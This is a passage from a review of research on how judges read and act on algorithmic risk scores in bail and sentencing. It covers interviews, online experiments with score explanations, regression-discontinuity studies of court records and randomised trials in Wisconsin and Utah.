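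Other judges questioned specific factors. Williams worried that her county's tool gave too much weight to unemployment or to not finishing school, since some groups are more likely to have these disadvantages without being dangerous. She also noted that information from interviews with defendants might be inaccurate and that the criminal history might be incomplete. Despite these objections, she used scores to settle her uncertainty in some cases, so recognising a weakness did not always lead her to discount the result.

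Garcia also rejected low scores. She said the tool ignored juvenile records, victims and weapons, and she was particularly concerned about extended magazines, which let a gun hold more ammunition than usual. Months after the interview, Esthappan watched her decide six cases in 30 minutes using a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant was charged with felony battery involving an extended magazine. The public defender was arguing for release based on a low score when Garcia interrupted and ordered detention.

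The judge had identified a fact that the tool omitted. But an omitted fact justifies a different estimate only if it changes the risk, and the article contains no evidence on whether people charged with such weapons are more likely to miss court or be arrested again. The tool also considered the current charge, so part of what alarmed her may already have affected the score. Even if the defendant's chance of rearrest was low, her decision might have been right because of the harm he could do, which a score for any new arrest does not measure.

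Judges could also cite a score without checking it. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes used a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. If the victim wanted the defendant locked up, Hall could say that the risk assessment and the law guided his choice of bond. None of the practitioners in Eau Claire had mentioned protection from blame, but Hall described it openly. His example supports the warning that a score can help a judge defend a decision more than it helps the judge examine it.

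In most hearings that Esthappan observed, the judge began by stating that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges cited the score when it supported their decisions and said "despite the [risk score]" when it did not. They had political reasons to be cautious about release. One feared that a defendant she had released would hurt someone and appear on the news, whereas nobody holds a judge publicly accountable for detaining a person who would have behaved well.

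The interviews show that judges used scores selectively, but they are weaker evidence for Esthappan's conclusion that this served to legitimise punitive decisions. Hall's example was about resisting a demand for detention, and Judge Miller advised following the tool's data over a judge's instincts when considering release on recognizance. The 50 hours of observation covered only one of the four courts. Esthappan does not count how often judges cited a high score to justify detention or a low one to justify release, and acknowledges that interviews cannot show systematically how these practices affect who goes to jail.

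### Sentencing judges in Virginia

Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment is the guidelines worksheet used to recommend alternative sentences for low-risk drug and property offenders. For larceny, it has five factors: age at the time of the offence, gender, adult felony convictions, adult incarcerations, and whether the person was under legal restraint, such as probation, at the time. A sentencing judge could check most of these against the rest of the file in a few minutes.

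The state's chief justice supported the survey, and 85 judges replied, 53% of those surveyed. Garrett and Monahan report that a strong majority agreed that sentences for eligible offenders should take account of the risk of new crimes. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third usually did. About half gave it the same weight as their own experience, while a third relied mainly on experience.

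About ten judges (12%) disliked using risk assessment at sentencing or preferred their own judgement. One reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." This judge objects to prediction itself, and showing the factors is unlikely to change that. A judge who does not read the worksheet also cannot notice errors in it.

Many judges had a practical problem with the recommendations. In *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018) found that a strong majority considered the alternatives to imprisonment in their area inadequate at best. Garrett and Monahan reported that 70% rated local treatment resources "less than adequate" and another 5% called them virtually non-existent. One judge found the assessment useful but said that several counties in the circuit had no inpatient treatment. Such a judge may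 check every factor and agree that the defendant is low risk, but have nowhere suitable to send him.

Time was a concern at sentencing too. Two thirds of the judges opposed a rule requiring a written reason for denying a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. One judge estimated that the explanation would take 3 to 10 minutes per case, about as long as a whole release hearing in the courts Esthappan studied. Sentencing judges may have fuller files than bail judges but still lack the time to record how they dealt with a score.

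In follow-up interviews reported in *Risk and Resources*, Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019) found that some Virginia judges knew and welcomed the tool's benefits, while others knew nothing of its function or the evidence behind it. A worksheet cannot give judges this knowledge, since they can see "prior adult felony convictions" on it without learning that the total is meant to identify people who can safely avoid prison. The survey measured how many judges said they considered the recommendation, but not how many checked the entries that produced it.

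### Did seeing the factors make the difference?

Virginia and Pennsylvania offer the closest comparison of how much judges are shown about a risk score, with Virginia's judges shown more. Both states use public, points-based tools at sentencing, and the tools share several factors. Most Virginia respondents said they were familiar with their tool, while nearly all the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed had at least one false belief about theirs. The factors listed on Virginia's worksheet may not explain this difference.

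But Virginia had used its tool statewide since 2002, about 15 years before the survey, while Pennsylvania's was less than three years old at the time of the interviews. Virginia's worksheet also recommends a lighter punishment, which matters more to a sentencing judge than Pennsylvania's advice to obtain more information. The studies measured knowledge differently too. Virginia's judges rated their own familiarity, while Pruss could compare what judges told her with how the tool worked. The follow-up interviews in Virginia suggest that some judges there would also have done poorly by Pruss's measure.

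The pretrial studies are even harder to compare with Pennsylvania, because risk is more directly relevant to release than to a sentence. Practitioners in Eau Claire welcomed COMPAS ratings before and after trial without seeing how the facts produced them, so judges can accept a score without a factor-level explanation.

Local relationships and training also affect how judges use scores. In the southern county that Esthappan studied, judges were more sceptical of risk assessments than elsewhere and did not know the pretrial officers who prepared them. One of the think-aloud judges reported being asked in training to follow the PSA's recommendations because the court was trying to evaluate the tool. One of the researchers, who had attended that training, remembered a milder message, that judges kept their discretion but nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. A judge who took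 this as an instruction might defer to a score even after reading every factor.

The groups differed most clearly in how specific their objections were. Pennsylvania judges could criticise age only as a factor in general, while Garcia could attribute one man's high score to his record, and a think-aloud judge could dispute one young man's score of 2. This follows fairly directly from what the judges knew about the score, whatever their attitude to risk assessment. But the think-aloud judge had misunderstood the score, so a specific objection is not necessarily correct.

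All of these comparisons depend on judges' accounts of themselves. Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how much algorithmic advice affected them, and judges have a professional reason to play down its influence. Two of the judges who said they relied mainly on the factors also described following the recommendation in some cases. Garcia is the only judge in these studies whose account can be compared with a detailed description of a hearing. She had said she rejected low scores when a powerful weapon was involved, and she did so at that hearing.

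## Experiments that add explanations to a score

Unlike an interview, an experiment can test the display itself, because researchers randomly assign people different versions of a report on the same defendant and compare their decisions. Participants have included judges, other court practitioners, jurors and, most often, members of the public who take part online for a few dollars.

### Judges who received reasons instead of a prediction

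Early research with judges concerned psychologists' opinions about violence rather than calculated scores. Dolores's doctoral dissertation, *The impact of differential forms of risk communication on judicial decision-making*, asked judges whether they would release defendants in hypothetical cases into the community. Judges who received the risk factors and ways of managing them were more likely to choose release than judges who received a prediction of violence. Describing the possible consequences as mild or severe made no difference. Dolores's supervisor, Redding, published an article on the same subject, *The Effects of Different Forms of Risk Communication on Judicial Decision Making* (2009), a year before Pennsylvania passed the statute that required its sentencing tool.

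The result suggests that reasons can make judges more lenient than a bare prediction does, but these reasons came with advice. A judge who learns that a defendant is dangerous when he drinks, and that a treatment programme could supervise his drinking, also has a plan for managing the risk. A points table offers no such plan, and nobody can change a defendant's age or past convictions. Dolores measured what judges decided but not whether they decided well. Judges who found the psychologist's opinion clear also tended to find it valuable, but they might have valued a clear opinion even if it was wrong.

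*Communicating violence risk*, a thesis on hearings about compulsory psychiatric treatment, found only four earlier studies of how descriptions of risk affect decisions. It also reports what judges thought of five kinds of description as evidence. Their preferences matter to anyone designing a risk report, but a judge may prefer a format that does not improve the decision.

### Testing points at sentencing

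Before Pennsylvania adopted its sentencing tool, its commission tested ways of displaying a prototype. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) describes an online experiment conducted in summer 2013 with 200 practitioners in four counties, including 73 probation officers, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders and 24 judges. The prototype had eight factors and a scale of 0 to 14 points. It counted prior arrests, whereas the adopted tool counts convictions.

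Each participant read one-page summaries of six real cases, two each of burglary, theft and drug crime. For every case, the participant estimated the chance of a new arrest within three years, saw the risk score, estimated the chance again, and chose a sentence. Random assignment determined which version of the score a person saw:

- the total alone
- the total, with the points for each factor that had added any
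- the total, with the points for all eight factors and the most that each could add

All participants also saw the rearrest rate for every possible score, in either a table or a bar chart. They didn't have to guess what a score of 9 meant, so any difference between the three groups would come from the information about factors. The longest version also showed which facts the tool had checked but given no points.

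The design has two weaknesses as a test of whether judges can question a score. With 24 judges and three versions, only about eight judges saw each version, far too few to detect anything but a very large difference in how judges responded. The researchers also varied how they displayed the score but not whether it was correct, so they could measure whether the points changed people's estimates and sentences, but not whether anyone would notice an error, such as a conviction that belonged to another person.

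The sample and materials were also unusual. About a fifth of those who received the invitation completed the survey (38% of the judges), and 34 of the 200 participants had already attended a session about the scale. The summaries condensed pre-sentence reports of 14 to 31 pages, so participants had much less information to compare with the score than a judge with the full report.

### Words, rates and overestimated risk

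*Communicating violence risk during testimony* reports an experiment on how 155 people who had served on criminal juries read risk estimates that came without their factors. They predicted the most violence when they read only a category, such as "medium risk", or only a list of the interventions the defendant needed. They predicted less when the description included a reoffending rate. The result for interventions seems to conflict with Dolores's, since judges who read about risk management were more willing to release. The experiments differed in both their participants and their questions, but together they suggest that more descriptive reports don't always make readers more lenient.

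Category labels, however, seem to convey better than rates which defendant is riskier. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarises an experiment with the Static-99R, a risk tool for people convicted of sexual offences. Prospective jurors clearly distinguished a high-scoring offender from a low-scoring one when they read category labels, but gave the two men nearly identical ratings when they read reoffending rates. Since a rate still helps to keep the estimate realistic, this is a reason to print both.

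Readers may still think the risk is higher than it is. *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies in which participants overestimated risk whatever the format. Ruback and colleagues cite research in which people saw more risk in "1 in 10" than in "10 percent", and were more willing to detain someone described as having a 26% chance of violence than someone described as having a 74% chance of no violence. Telling a judge that "35 of every 100 people" in a band reoffended is clear, but it could make the risk seem higher than "35 percent" would.

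### People add what the score has already counted

The larger experiments used members of the public. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) trained a pretrial risk tool on US court records and recruited 554 online workers. Each worker read descriptions of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. The control group did not see the tool's score, while the other group saw the score without an explanation.

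Green and Chen marked each estimate with the formula

accuracy = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the estimated probability and *y* is 1 if the person missed court or was arrested and 0 if not. If a defendant stayed out of trouble, an estimate of 0% earned 1, an estimate of 50% earned 0.75 and an estimate of 100% earned nothing. Participants averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, but the tool alone averaged 0.807. More confident participants did worse than less confident ones.

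One cause of the shortfall was what Green and Chen describe as essentially double counting. Participants tended to go above the tool's estimate for younger defendants and for people with more arrests, convictions or missed hearings, although the tool had already used all these facts. A factor-level explanation might help to prevent this by listing the factors behind the estimate.

### Listing the factors did not improve accuracy

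The same researchers, Green and Chen, tested that remedy in a larger experiment in March 2019, described in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They assigned 1,156 people to six versions of a pretrial task, each with 40 defendants. One version listed the factors that had made the tool's estimate notably higher or lower. Another 732 people did the same kind of task with loan applicants.

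People who saw the list were more accurate than people who saw no score, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw the score alone, in either the pretrial or the loan task. The analysis compared accuracy, reliance and racial gaps. It did not measure double counting separately, so the list may have reduced double counting without improving the final estimates.

The most accurate version contained no explanation. Participants made their own estimate, then saw the tool's and could revise theirs. To compare versions, Green and Chen calculated how much of the distance between unaided people and the tool each version closed:

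gain = (*S*ᵥ − *S*₀) / (*S*ₜ − *S*₀)

*S*ᵥ is participants' average accuracy with a given version, *S*₀ is their average without a score, and *S*ₜ is the tool's average. In the pretrial task, unaided participants averaged 0.750 and the tool averaged 0.803. Seeing the score alone raised participants' average to 0.774, a gain of 46%. Judging the case before seeing the score raised it to 0.782, a gain of 60%. The difference is small, but it appeared in the loan task too.

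Judging first also reduced a racial difference in how far participants moved towards the tool's estimate. When that estimate was higher than the one people made unaided, participants who saw only the score moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants and only 12% of the way for white defendants, a difference of 38 percentage points. Among those who judged first, the difference was 7 points, and participants still moved further for Black defendants.

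Telling participants the outcome after each case made them less accurate. Each outcome was a yes or a no, and participants began to give more extreme answers, including many more estimates of 0%. Judges get the same sort of feedback when they hear that a released defendant was arrested again, and it doesn't help them much in assessing whether an estimate of 30% was sensible.

### A test of attributions and counterfactuals

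*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) compared different kinds of explanation. The researchers recruited 559 people online and showed each of them 30 defendants from the Broward County records that ProPublica had used to study COMPAS. The scores came from the researchers' own six-factor model. Some participants saw feature attributions, which listed the factors that pushed the score above or below the average. Others saw three counterfactuals, each describing changes to the factors that would have moved the defendant into or out of the high-risk group.

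| Added to the score | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 56% |
| All the factors, in order of influence | 0.76 | 54% |
| Only the most influential factor in each direction | 0.75 | 47% |
| Counterfactuals that could change any factor | 0.75 | 45% |
| Counterfactuals limited to age, prior convictions and seriousness of the charge | 0.74 | 38% |

None of the explanations made participants significantly more accurate than the score alone did. Participants still rated most of the explanations moderately useful, and those who found an explanation more useful were no more accurate than the rest.

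The most promising result came from cases where the score did not match the outcome, such as a high score for someone who did not reoffend. In these cases, people who saw counterfactuals that could change any factor did better than people who saw only the score. No other type of explanation had this effect. The counterfactuals may have helped people catch mistakes, but there is another possible reason for the result.

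Suppose a participant distrusts every score of 70% and answers 50% instead. The participant's accuracy rises from 0.51 to 0.75 for each defendant who does not reoffend, but falls from 0.91 to 0.75 for each one who does. The participant has improved on all the "wrong" scores without being able to identify any of them. If 70% of these defendants do reoffend, average accuracy falls by 0.04. A display that only made people more doubtful would therefore pass a test that covered only the wrong scores.

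The counterfactual group's results fit this explanation, since its overall accuracy was no higher than that of people who saw only the score. There is also some evidence of real insight, because this was the only group whose opinion of the tool's accuracy tracked how accurate it had been in their 30 cases.

Some participants used counterfactuals much as their designers hope. One wrote that they lowered the estimate when a defendant was close to the age at which the score would have dropped. Yacoby and colleagues tried to teach pretrial judges to make this adjustment, but the judges disregarded the counterfactuals once they understood them. Another participant noticed that the model would have given one man a lower score if he had been charged with more juvenile misdemeanours, which is a good reason to question the model. A third complained that the examples "told me how the algorithm could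 have decided differently but not why".

The reactions may have differed because the tasks were different. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to predict behaviour, so a fact about how the model worked could be useful in itself. The judges had to decide what to do with a defendant, and a description of a slightly different person seemed irrelevant.

### Nothing in the file for participants to check

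Both teams gave participants all the factors the tool had used, plus the defendant's race and gender, and almost nothing else. Participants could not find out that a court had dismissed a charge, or that one of three convictions belonged to another man with the same name. The explanations could help them weigh the same few facts differently, but the tool already weighed those facts better than most participants did. The experiments are therefore good evidence against expecting a list of influential factors to improve people's predictions, but much weaker evidence about whether the list helps a judge who can compare it with court records.

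The explanations also left out the size of each factor's effect. Participants saw a list of factor names, sometimes in order of influence, so they could not subtract the effect of a doubtful conviction, which a judge could do with Ruback and colleagues' longer versions.

A readable model might not have solved the problem. Green and Chen cite earlier research in which people working with a simple model performed no better than people with a black box, and people failed to detect a model's mistakes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept a computer's advice but no more accurate. The task was unrelated to courts, but the result fits the critics' fear that explanations merely reassure judges.

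### Warning people that a tool is biased

A report can also include a warning about the tool instead of an explanation of the score. Wisconsin requires written warnings with COMPAS reports. Ibrahim and colleagues told all their participants that the predictions were "not 100% accurate", so their experiment could not measure the effect of that warning.

Daish and colleagues tested a more specific warning. They asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole, using altered versions of the Broward County records in which race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from a supposed AI system, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the system's racial bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each factor contributed to it. The order of the three parts varied by participant.

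The researchers simulated the recommendations and charts. They made exactly half the recommendations right and generated the bias figures at random. This let them control what participants saw, but it also meant that participants could not use the charts to work out which recommendations to reject.

Accuracy was about 60% throughout. People agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because half the recommendations were right, we can estimate from these averages that people followed about 68% of the right recommendations and 49% of the wrong ones without the chart, and about 66% and 47% with it. With the chart, people followed slightly fewer recommendations of both kinds and were no better at telling right from wrong ones.

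Daish and colleagues' main claim is that the chart made decisions fairer. They calculated the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates, and the average gap was smallest with the chart. The unequal number of decisions makes this claim hard to accept. A person with no racial bias who makes only four decisions about each group will often be more accurate on one group by luck, and luck matters less as the number of decisions grows.

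| Condition | Decisions per racial group | Reported gap, percentage points | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4 | 26.6 | about 27 |
| Recommendation | 8 | 16.7 | about 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 16 | 11.1 | about 14 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a person has the same 60% chance of being right about every candidate. On that assumption, the gaps would have shrunk by about as much even if the chart had no effect. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle whether the chart narrowed the gaps.

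They also report that the share of parole denials given to people who later reoffended was 45% without advice, 53% with it and 63% with the chart. The same imbalance may have affected this result. Half the candidates reoffended, so random denials would be right half the time. An average of 45% is therefore odd for people whose decisions were right 60% of the time. Participants who denied parole to only one or two of their eight candidates probably distorted the average, because their percentages were extreme.

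Participants also found the system harder to use with the chart, rating its ease of use at 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without it. Only about 60% correctly identified which group the bias was hurting, and a busy judge might be less likely to do so.

### A better estimate can still change the sentence for the worse

Most of these experiments treat a more accurate estimate as an improvement. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that a judge estimates the risk, then decides how much it should count against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty. A score could improve the estimate and also make risk seem more important to the judge.

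In one experiment, 2,140 members of the public made predictions and decisions about defendants or applicants for home improvement loans. A risk tool made their predictions more accurate in both settings. But in the pretrial setting it also made people react more strongly to each increase in the risk they perceived, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting it made them more cautious at every level of risk and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

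Even when shown the factors, a judge could understand every point in a score, correct a false conviction, and still give the corrected risk too much weight. The danger is greater at sentencing, where preventing new crimes is only one aim. A page of factors and points might even keep the judge's attention on risk for longer, though none of these experiments tested that.

Green and Chen describe two earlier experiments with simulated sentencing. In one, seeing a risk assessment led 83 law students to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In the other, it made 340 judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The second result is especially worrying because judges pass real sentences, and because the assessment widened a social difference. Neither experiment can show whether the assessment changed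 participants' estimates of risk or the importance they gave to risk.

### How far the results apply to judges

Green and Chen defend the use of lay participants by arguing that judges are prone to many of the same biases, and that behaviour in their earlier experiments resembled what other researchers found in real courts. But they also cite evidence that experts and laypeople can differ. Experts overrode some of a tool's mistakes in some settings, but made poorer use of forecasts than laypeople did in others.

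The results about reading and arithmetic probably transfer best to judges. A judge, like an online worker, can count a missed hearing again after the score has already included it, and long experience with missed hearings might make this more tempting. The results about how much people rely on a tool are less likely to transfer. The online workers earned a few dollars, with a bonus for accurate predictions in some experiments, and nobody would blame them if a defendant they rated as safe committed a crime. They had no lawyers arguing over the record and no police reports or victims' statements to compare with the score.

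Hypothetical cases have some of the same limits even when real judges decide them. The judge reads a prepared summary, usually without other cases waiting, and no one goes to prison. Dolores's experiment showed that a display changed what judges chose on paper, but a judge who chooses release in a hypothetical case may hesitate when the defendant is in the courtroom and a victim objects.

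## What court records show about judges' use of scores

Court records cover decisions with consequences that an experiment can't imitate, since a real defendant goes home or to jail and the judge may have to answer for it. They contain the score, the decision and often the defendant's later arrests, but rarely the judge's reasons. For example, the economist Alex Albright notes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) that Kentucky's records do not show what a judge and a pretrial officer discussed before a bail decision. Because a judge can match a tool's advice without looking at it, researchers need to compare very similar defendants who received different scores to tell whether the score affected the decision.

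### Defendants on either side of a cutoff

Risk bands create such cases by accident. Someone one point below a cutoff has nearly the same record as someone one point above it, but the judge hears a different label. Economists call the comparison a regression discontinuity design. It has five steps:

1. Work out each defendant's points, even if the judge saw only the band.
2. Select the cases close to a cutoff.
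3. Check that defendants just below and just above it have similar ages, charges and records, and that staff did not adjust entries to move people across.
4. Fit the trend in decisions on each side and measure the gap between the two trends at the cutoff.
5. Look for anything else that changes at the same score, such as a rule requiring a hearing for high-risk defendants.

The jump at the cutoff is

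*J* = *D*₊ − *D*₋

where *D*₊ is the rate of a decision, such as money bail, that the cases at or above the cutoff predict for that score, and *D*₋ is the rate that the cases below it predict for the same score. Suppose "high risk" begins at 14 points, and judges set money bail for 60% of defendants with 12 points, 62% with 13, 74% with 14 and 76% with 15. The trend from below leads to 64% at 14 points, so *J* is 10 percentage points. A slightly worse record explains 2 points of the rise from 62% to 74%, and the label explains the other 10.

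A jump in judges' decisions at the cutoff between two risk labels shows that judges relied on the label for people near the cutoff, but not whether they were wise to do so. Its meaning also depends on what judges are shown. A judge told only "moderate" or "high" can't know that two defendants differ by a single point, while one who sees scores of 13 and 14 might take them very seriously and still treat the two people alike. The records would then show no jump, just as they would if the judge had ignored the tool.

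In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers used a date as the cutoff, comparing people booked into a Texas jail just before and just after the county adopted a risk score. After the change, judges released more people without requiring money, and fewer people stayed in jail before trial, mainly because of changes for poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, but there was some evidence that non-violent reoffending rose slightly. Because a comparison by date measures the effect of having the tool as a whole, it cannot show which part of the report the judges used.

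Even a modest jump can affect the rest of a case. Albright cites research by Cowgill, and by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, on how pretrial detention affects a defendant's chance of conviction.

### Kentucky added advice to a label judges already had

Kentucky's pretrial tool added up points for answers about the charge, the criminal record and personal circumstances, such as whether the defendant had a verified address. Totals of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge, who decided on bail in a few minutes. Officers told judges the risk level but not the points. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It did not change how the points were calculated and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

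Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests. The court data included only risk levels, so Albright reconstructed each defendant's point score from the individual answers. After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Judges had previously granted such release in 32% of all cases, so the increase was roughly 16 percentage points.

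For people near the cutoff at 14, Albright compared the jump after the law with the jump before it:

effect = *J*ₐ − *J*ᵦ

Here *J*ₐ is the jump after the law and *J*ᵦ is the jump before it. We subtract *J*ᵦ because judges already heard a score of 14 described as "high" before the law and may already have reacted to that label. By this measure, release without money bail rose by about 40% for defendants just inside the moderate band.

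The law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright therefore examined the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation stays the same. The jumps in release rates at that cutoff before and after the law implied that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30–40% for people near the cutoff where the recommendation changes. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low risk without a tool.

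Judges who already knew the level therefore decided differently once the state attached advice to it. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected them from blame, because a judge whose released defendant committed a crime could point to the legislature. Judge Hall described using a risk score in much the same way. Other explanations also fit the data. Some judges may have accepted the law as a statement of policy, and judges now had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though two words such as "flight risk" were enough.

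The recommendation also reflected a policy choice more than a finding about risk. About 90% of cases fell below 14 points. To match how lenient judges already were, the legislature would have had to recommend release only below 4 points. The points hadn't changed, so a judge who questioned the advice needed a justification for the threshold, which checking the defendant's factors would not have provided.

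A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no impact on incarceration. This is compatible with Albright's result for Kentucky, which is about whether judges required money bail. Some people would have paid bail and gone home anyway, so dropping the requirement does not always keep someone out of jail.

### Virginia's sentencing records

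Virginia judges receive a worksheet that lists the factors along with the recommendation, so the state's records are the best available evidence on how sentencing judges act when they can see what produced a result. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

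*Man and machine* reports that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the tool's advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Leniency towards young defendants partly explains why reoffending did not fall, because young people were more likely to reoffend. That leniency may still have been justified, since youth also reduces blame. Judges may have been just as lenient to the young before the tool existed, and the records cannot show whether any judge noticed age on the worksheet and discounted the score because of it.

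Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation to avoid prison. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. They assumed that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned some people because of warning signs the tool missed, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation showed.

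Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study by the management scholar Yi-Jen Ho of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The university calls the tool artificial intelligence, though it appears to be the same points-based worksheet. The tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell from these percentages how many people avoided jail.

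In the announcement, Ho also makes the stronger claim that following the tool reduces reoffending. About 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.71% when the judge chose incarceration. This comparison does not establish his claim, because judges chose whom to incarcerate. If they did so when they saw signs of danger missing from the worksheet, the people they incarcerated would reoffend more often even if prison had no effect on anyone. The gap could then be evidence that some judges had good reason to question the recommendation.

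The results by race make it harder to assume that judges had good reasons for every departure from the tool's recommendations. When the tool recommended an alternative punishment, judges declined it more often for Black offenders. According to Tulane University, Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to receive an alternative punishment, and their jail terms were about a month longer on average. Both Virginia studies suggest that judges departed from the tool in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. Showing judges the factors did not prevent this, because they could still treat a Black and a white defendant with the same low-risk recommendation differently.

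These effects are consistent with the finding that Virginia's reform barely changed incarceration overall. If 100 low-scoring people each serve a month less and 100 high-scoring people each serve a month more, total time served stays the same even though the tool has changed every sentence.

COMPAS produced a similar pattern at sentencing in Florida. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues analysed more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after COMPAS was introduced. People rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people rated high risk were much more likely. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the racial gap widened because their scores differed. The study compares outcomes over time rather than on either side of a score cutoff, so other changes in the county could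 have contributed. Unlike the Virginia studies, it attributes the wider gap to the scores, so a judge could reproduce the gap simply by following them.

### Trials that gave judges the report at random

Much of this research compares courts before and after a reform, which makes it hard to isolate the tool's effect. *Man and machine* cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%, enough to lower a 50% chance of incarceration to about 39%. But more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. A randomised trial can isolate the tool's effect because chance alone decides which cases include the score.

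*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) analysed the first such trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases in Wisconsin. Judges followed the PSA's recommendation in 70% of the cases where they received it. Receiving it did not significantly change how many errors they made, either by releasing people who went on to reoffend or by imposing cash bail on people who would not have reoffended. The result was similar for men and women and across racial groups.

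The second trial, in Utah, shows how often judges' decisions matched recommendations the judges had not seen. The percentages below come from Imai and colleagues' counts of judges' decisions in cases with and without the PSA.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released when the tool recommended release | 20% | 28% |
| Released when the tool did not recommend release | 15% | 16% |
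| Agreed with the tool overall | 42% | 48% |

Seeing the report led judges to release about 8 more of every 100 defendants with a release recommendation, instead of setting cash bail. It made almost no difference for the other defendants. A researcher with only the right-hand column might attribute all of the 48% agreement to the PSA, but judges matched its recommendations 42% of the time without seeing them. The 70% figure from Wisconsin also needs to be corrected for how often judges would have matched the recommendations without seeing them.

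Nor does the Utah trial show directly whether the judges were right to override the tool. In the group that saw the PSA, 14.8% of people who got cash bail against a release recommendation were arrested again within two years, compared with 11.8% of those whom the judge released as recommended. Judges may have picked out the riskier people, or cash bail may itself have made later arrests more likely. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types:

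- safe: not arrested again under either decision
- preventable: arrested again only if released
- backlash: arrested again only if given cash bail
- hopeless: arrested again under either decision

Cash bail prevents a new arrest only when a defendant would be rearrested without it but not with it. Each defendant receives only one of the two decisions, so no case file can show whether this was true of a particular defendant. Economists call a related difficulty the selective labels problem. Researchers can still estimate average results for groups if they make assumptions about what the judge knew.

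The Wisconsin trial may have found no improvement partly because the advice was poor. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations contained more errors than the decisions judges made alone, and were needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail. In Utah, the judges were harsher than the tool. The PSA calculates its scores in the same way everywhere, so the reversal must come from the local matrices, the defendants or the judges. Following the tool more often could therefore improve decisions in one state and worsen them in another.

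The matrix also affects how much harm a wrong entry can do. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes one that recommends only a signature bond, meaning release without paying money, for most defendants if their missed-hearing and new-arrest scores are both below 5. Under that matrix, the 22-year-old would lose that recommendation because the dismissed charge raised his new-arrest score from 3 to 5. The trials measured judges' decisions but did not test whether judges caught errors of this kind.

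### Whose overrides beat the tool

Judges vary widely in how well they override a tool, and an average across judges hides this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. The other 10%, only about six judges, did better.

The comparison works because the court assigned cases at random, so each judge received a similar mix of defendants. If two judges released the same share of defendants but the people one judge released got into less trouble, that judge probably chose better.

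To learn what separated the better judges from the worse ones, Angelova and colleagues collected details from case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and out-of-state addresses. *Man and machine* reports that these details helped a statistical model predict the better judges' decisions but not the worse judges' decisions. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though this was a weak predictor of whether someone would miss court or be arrested again.

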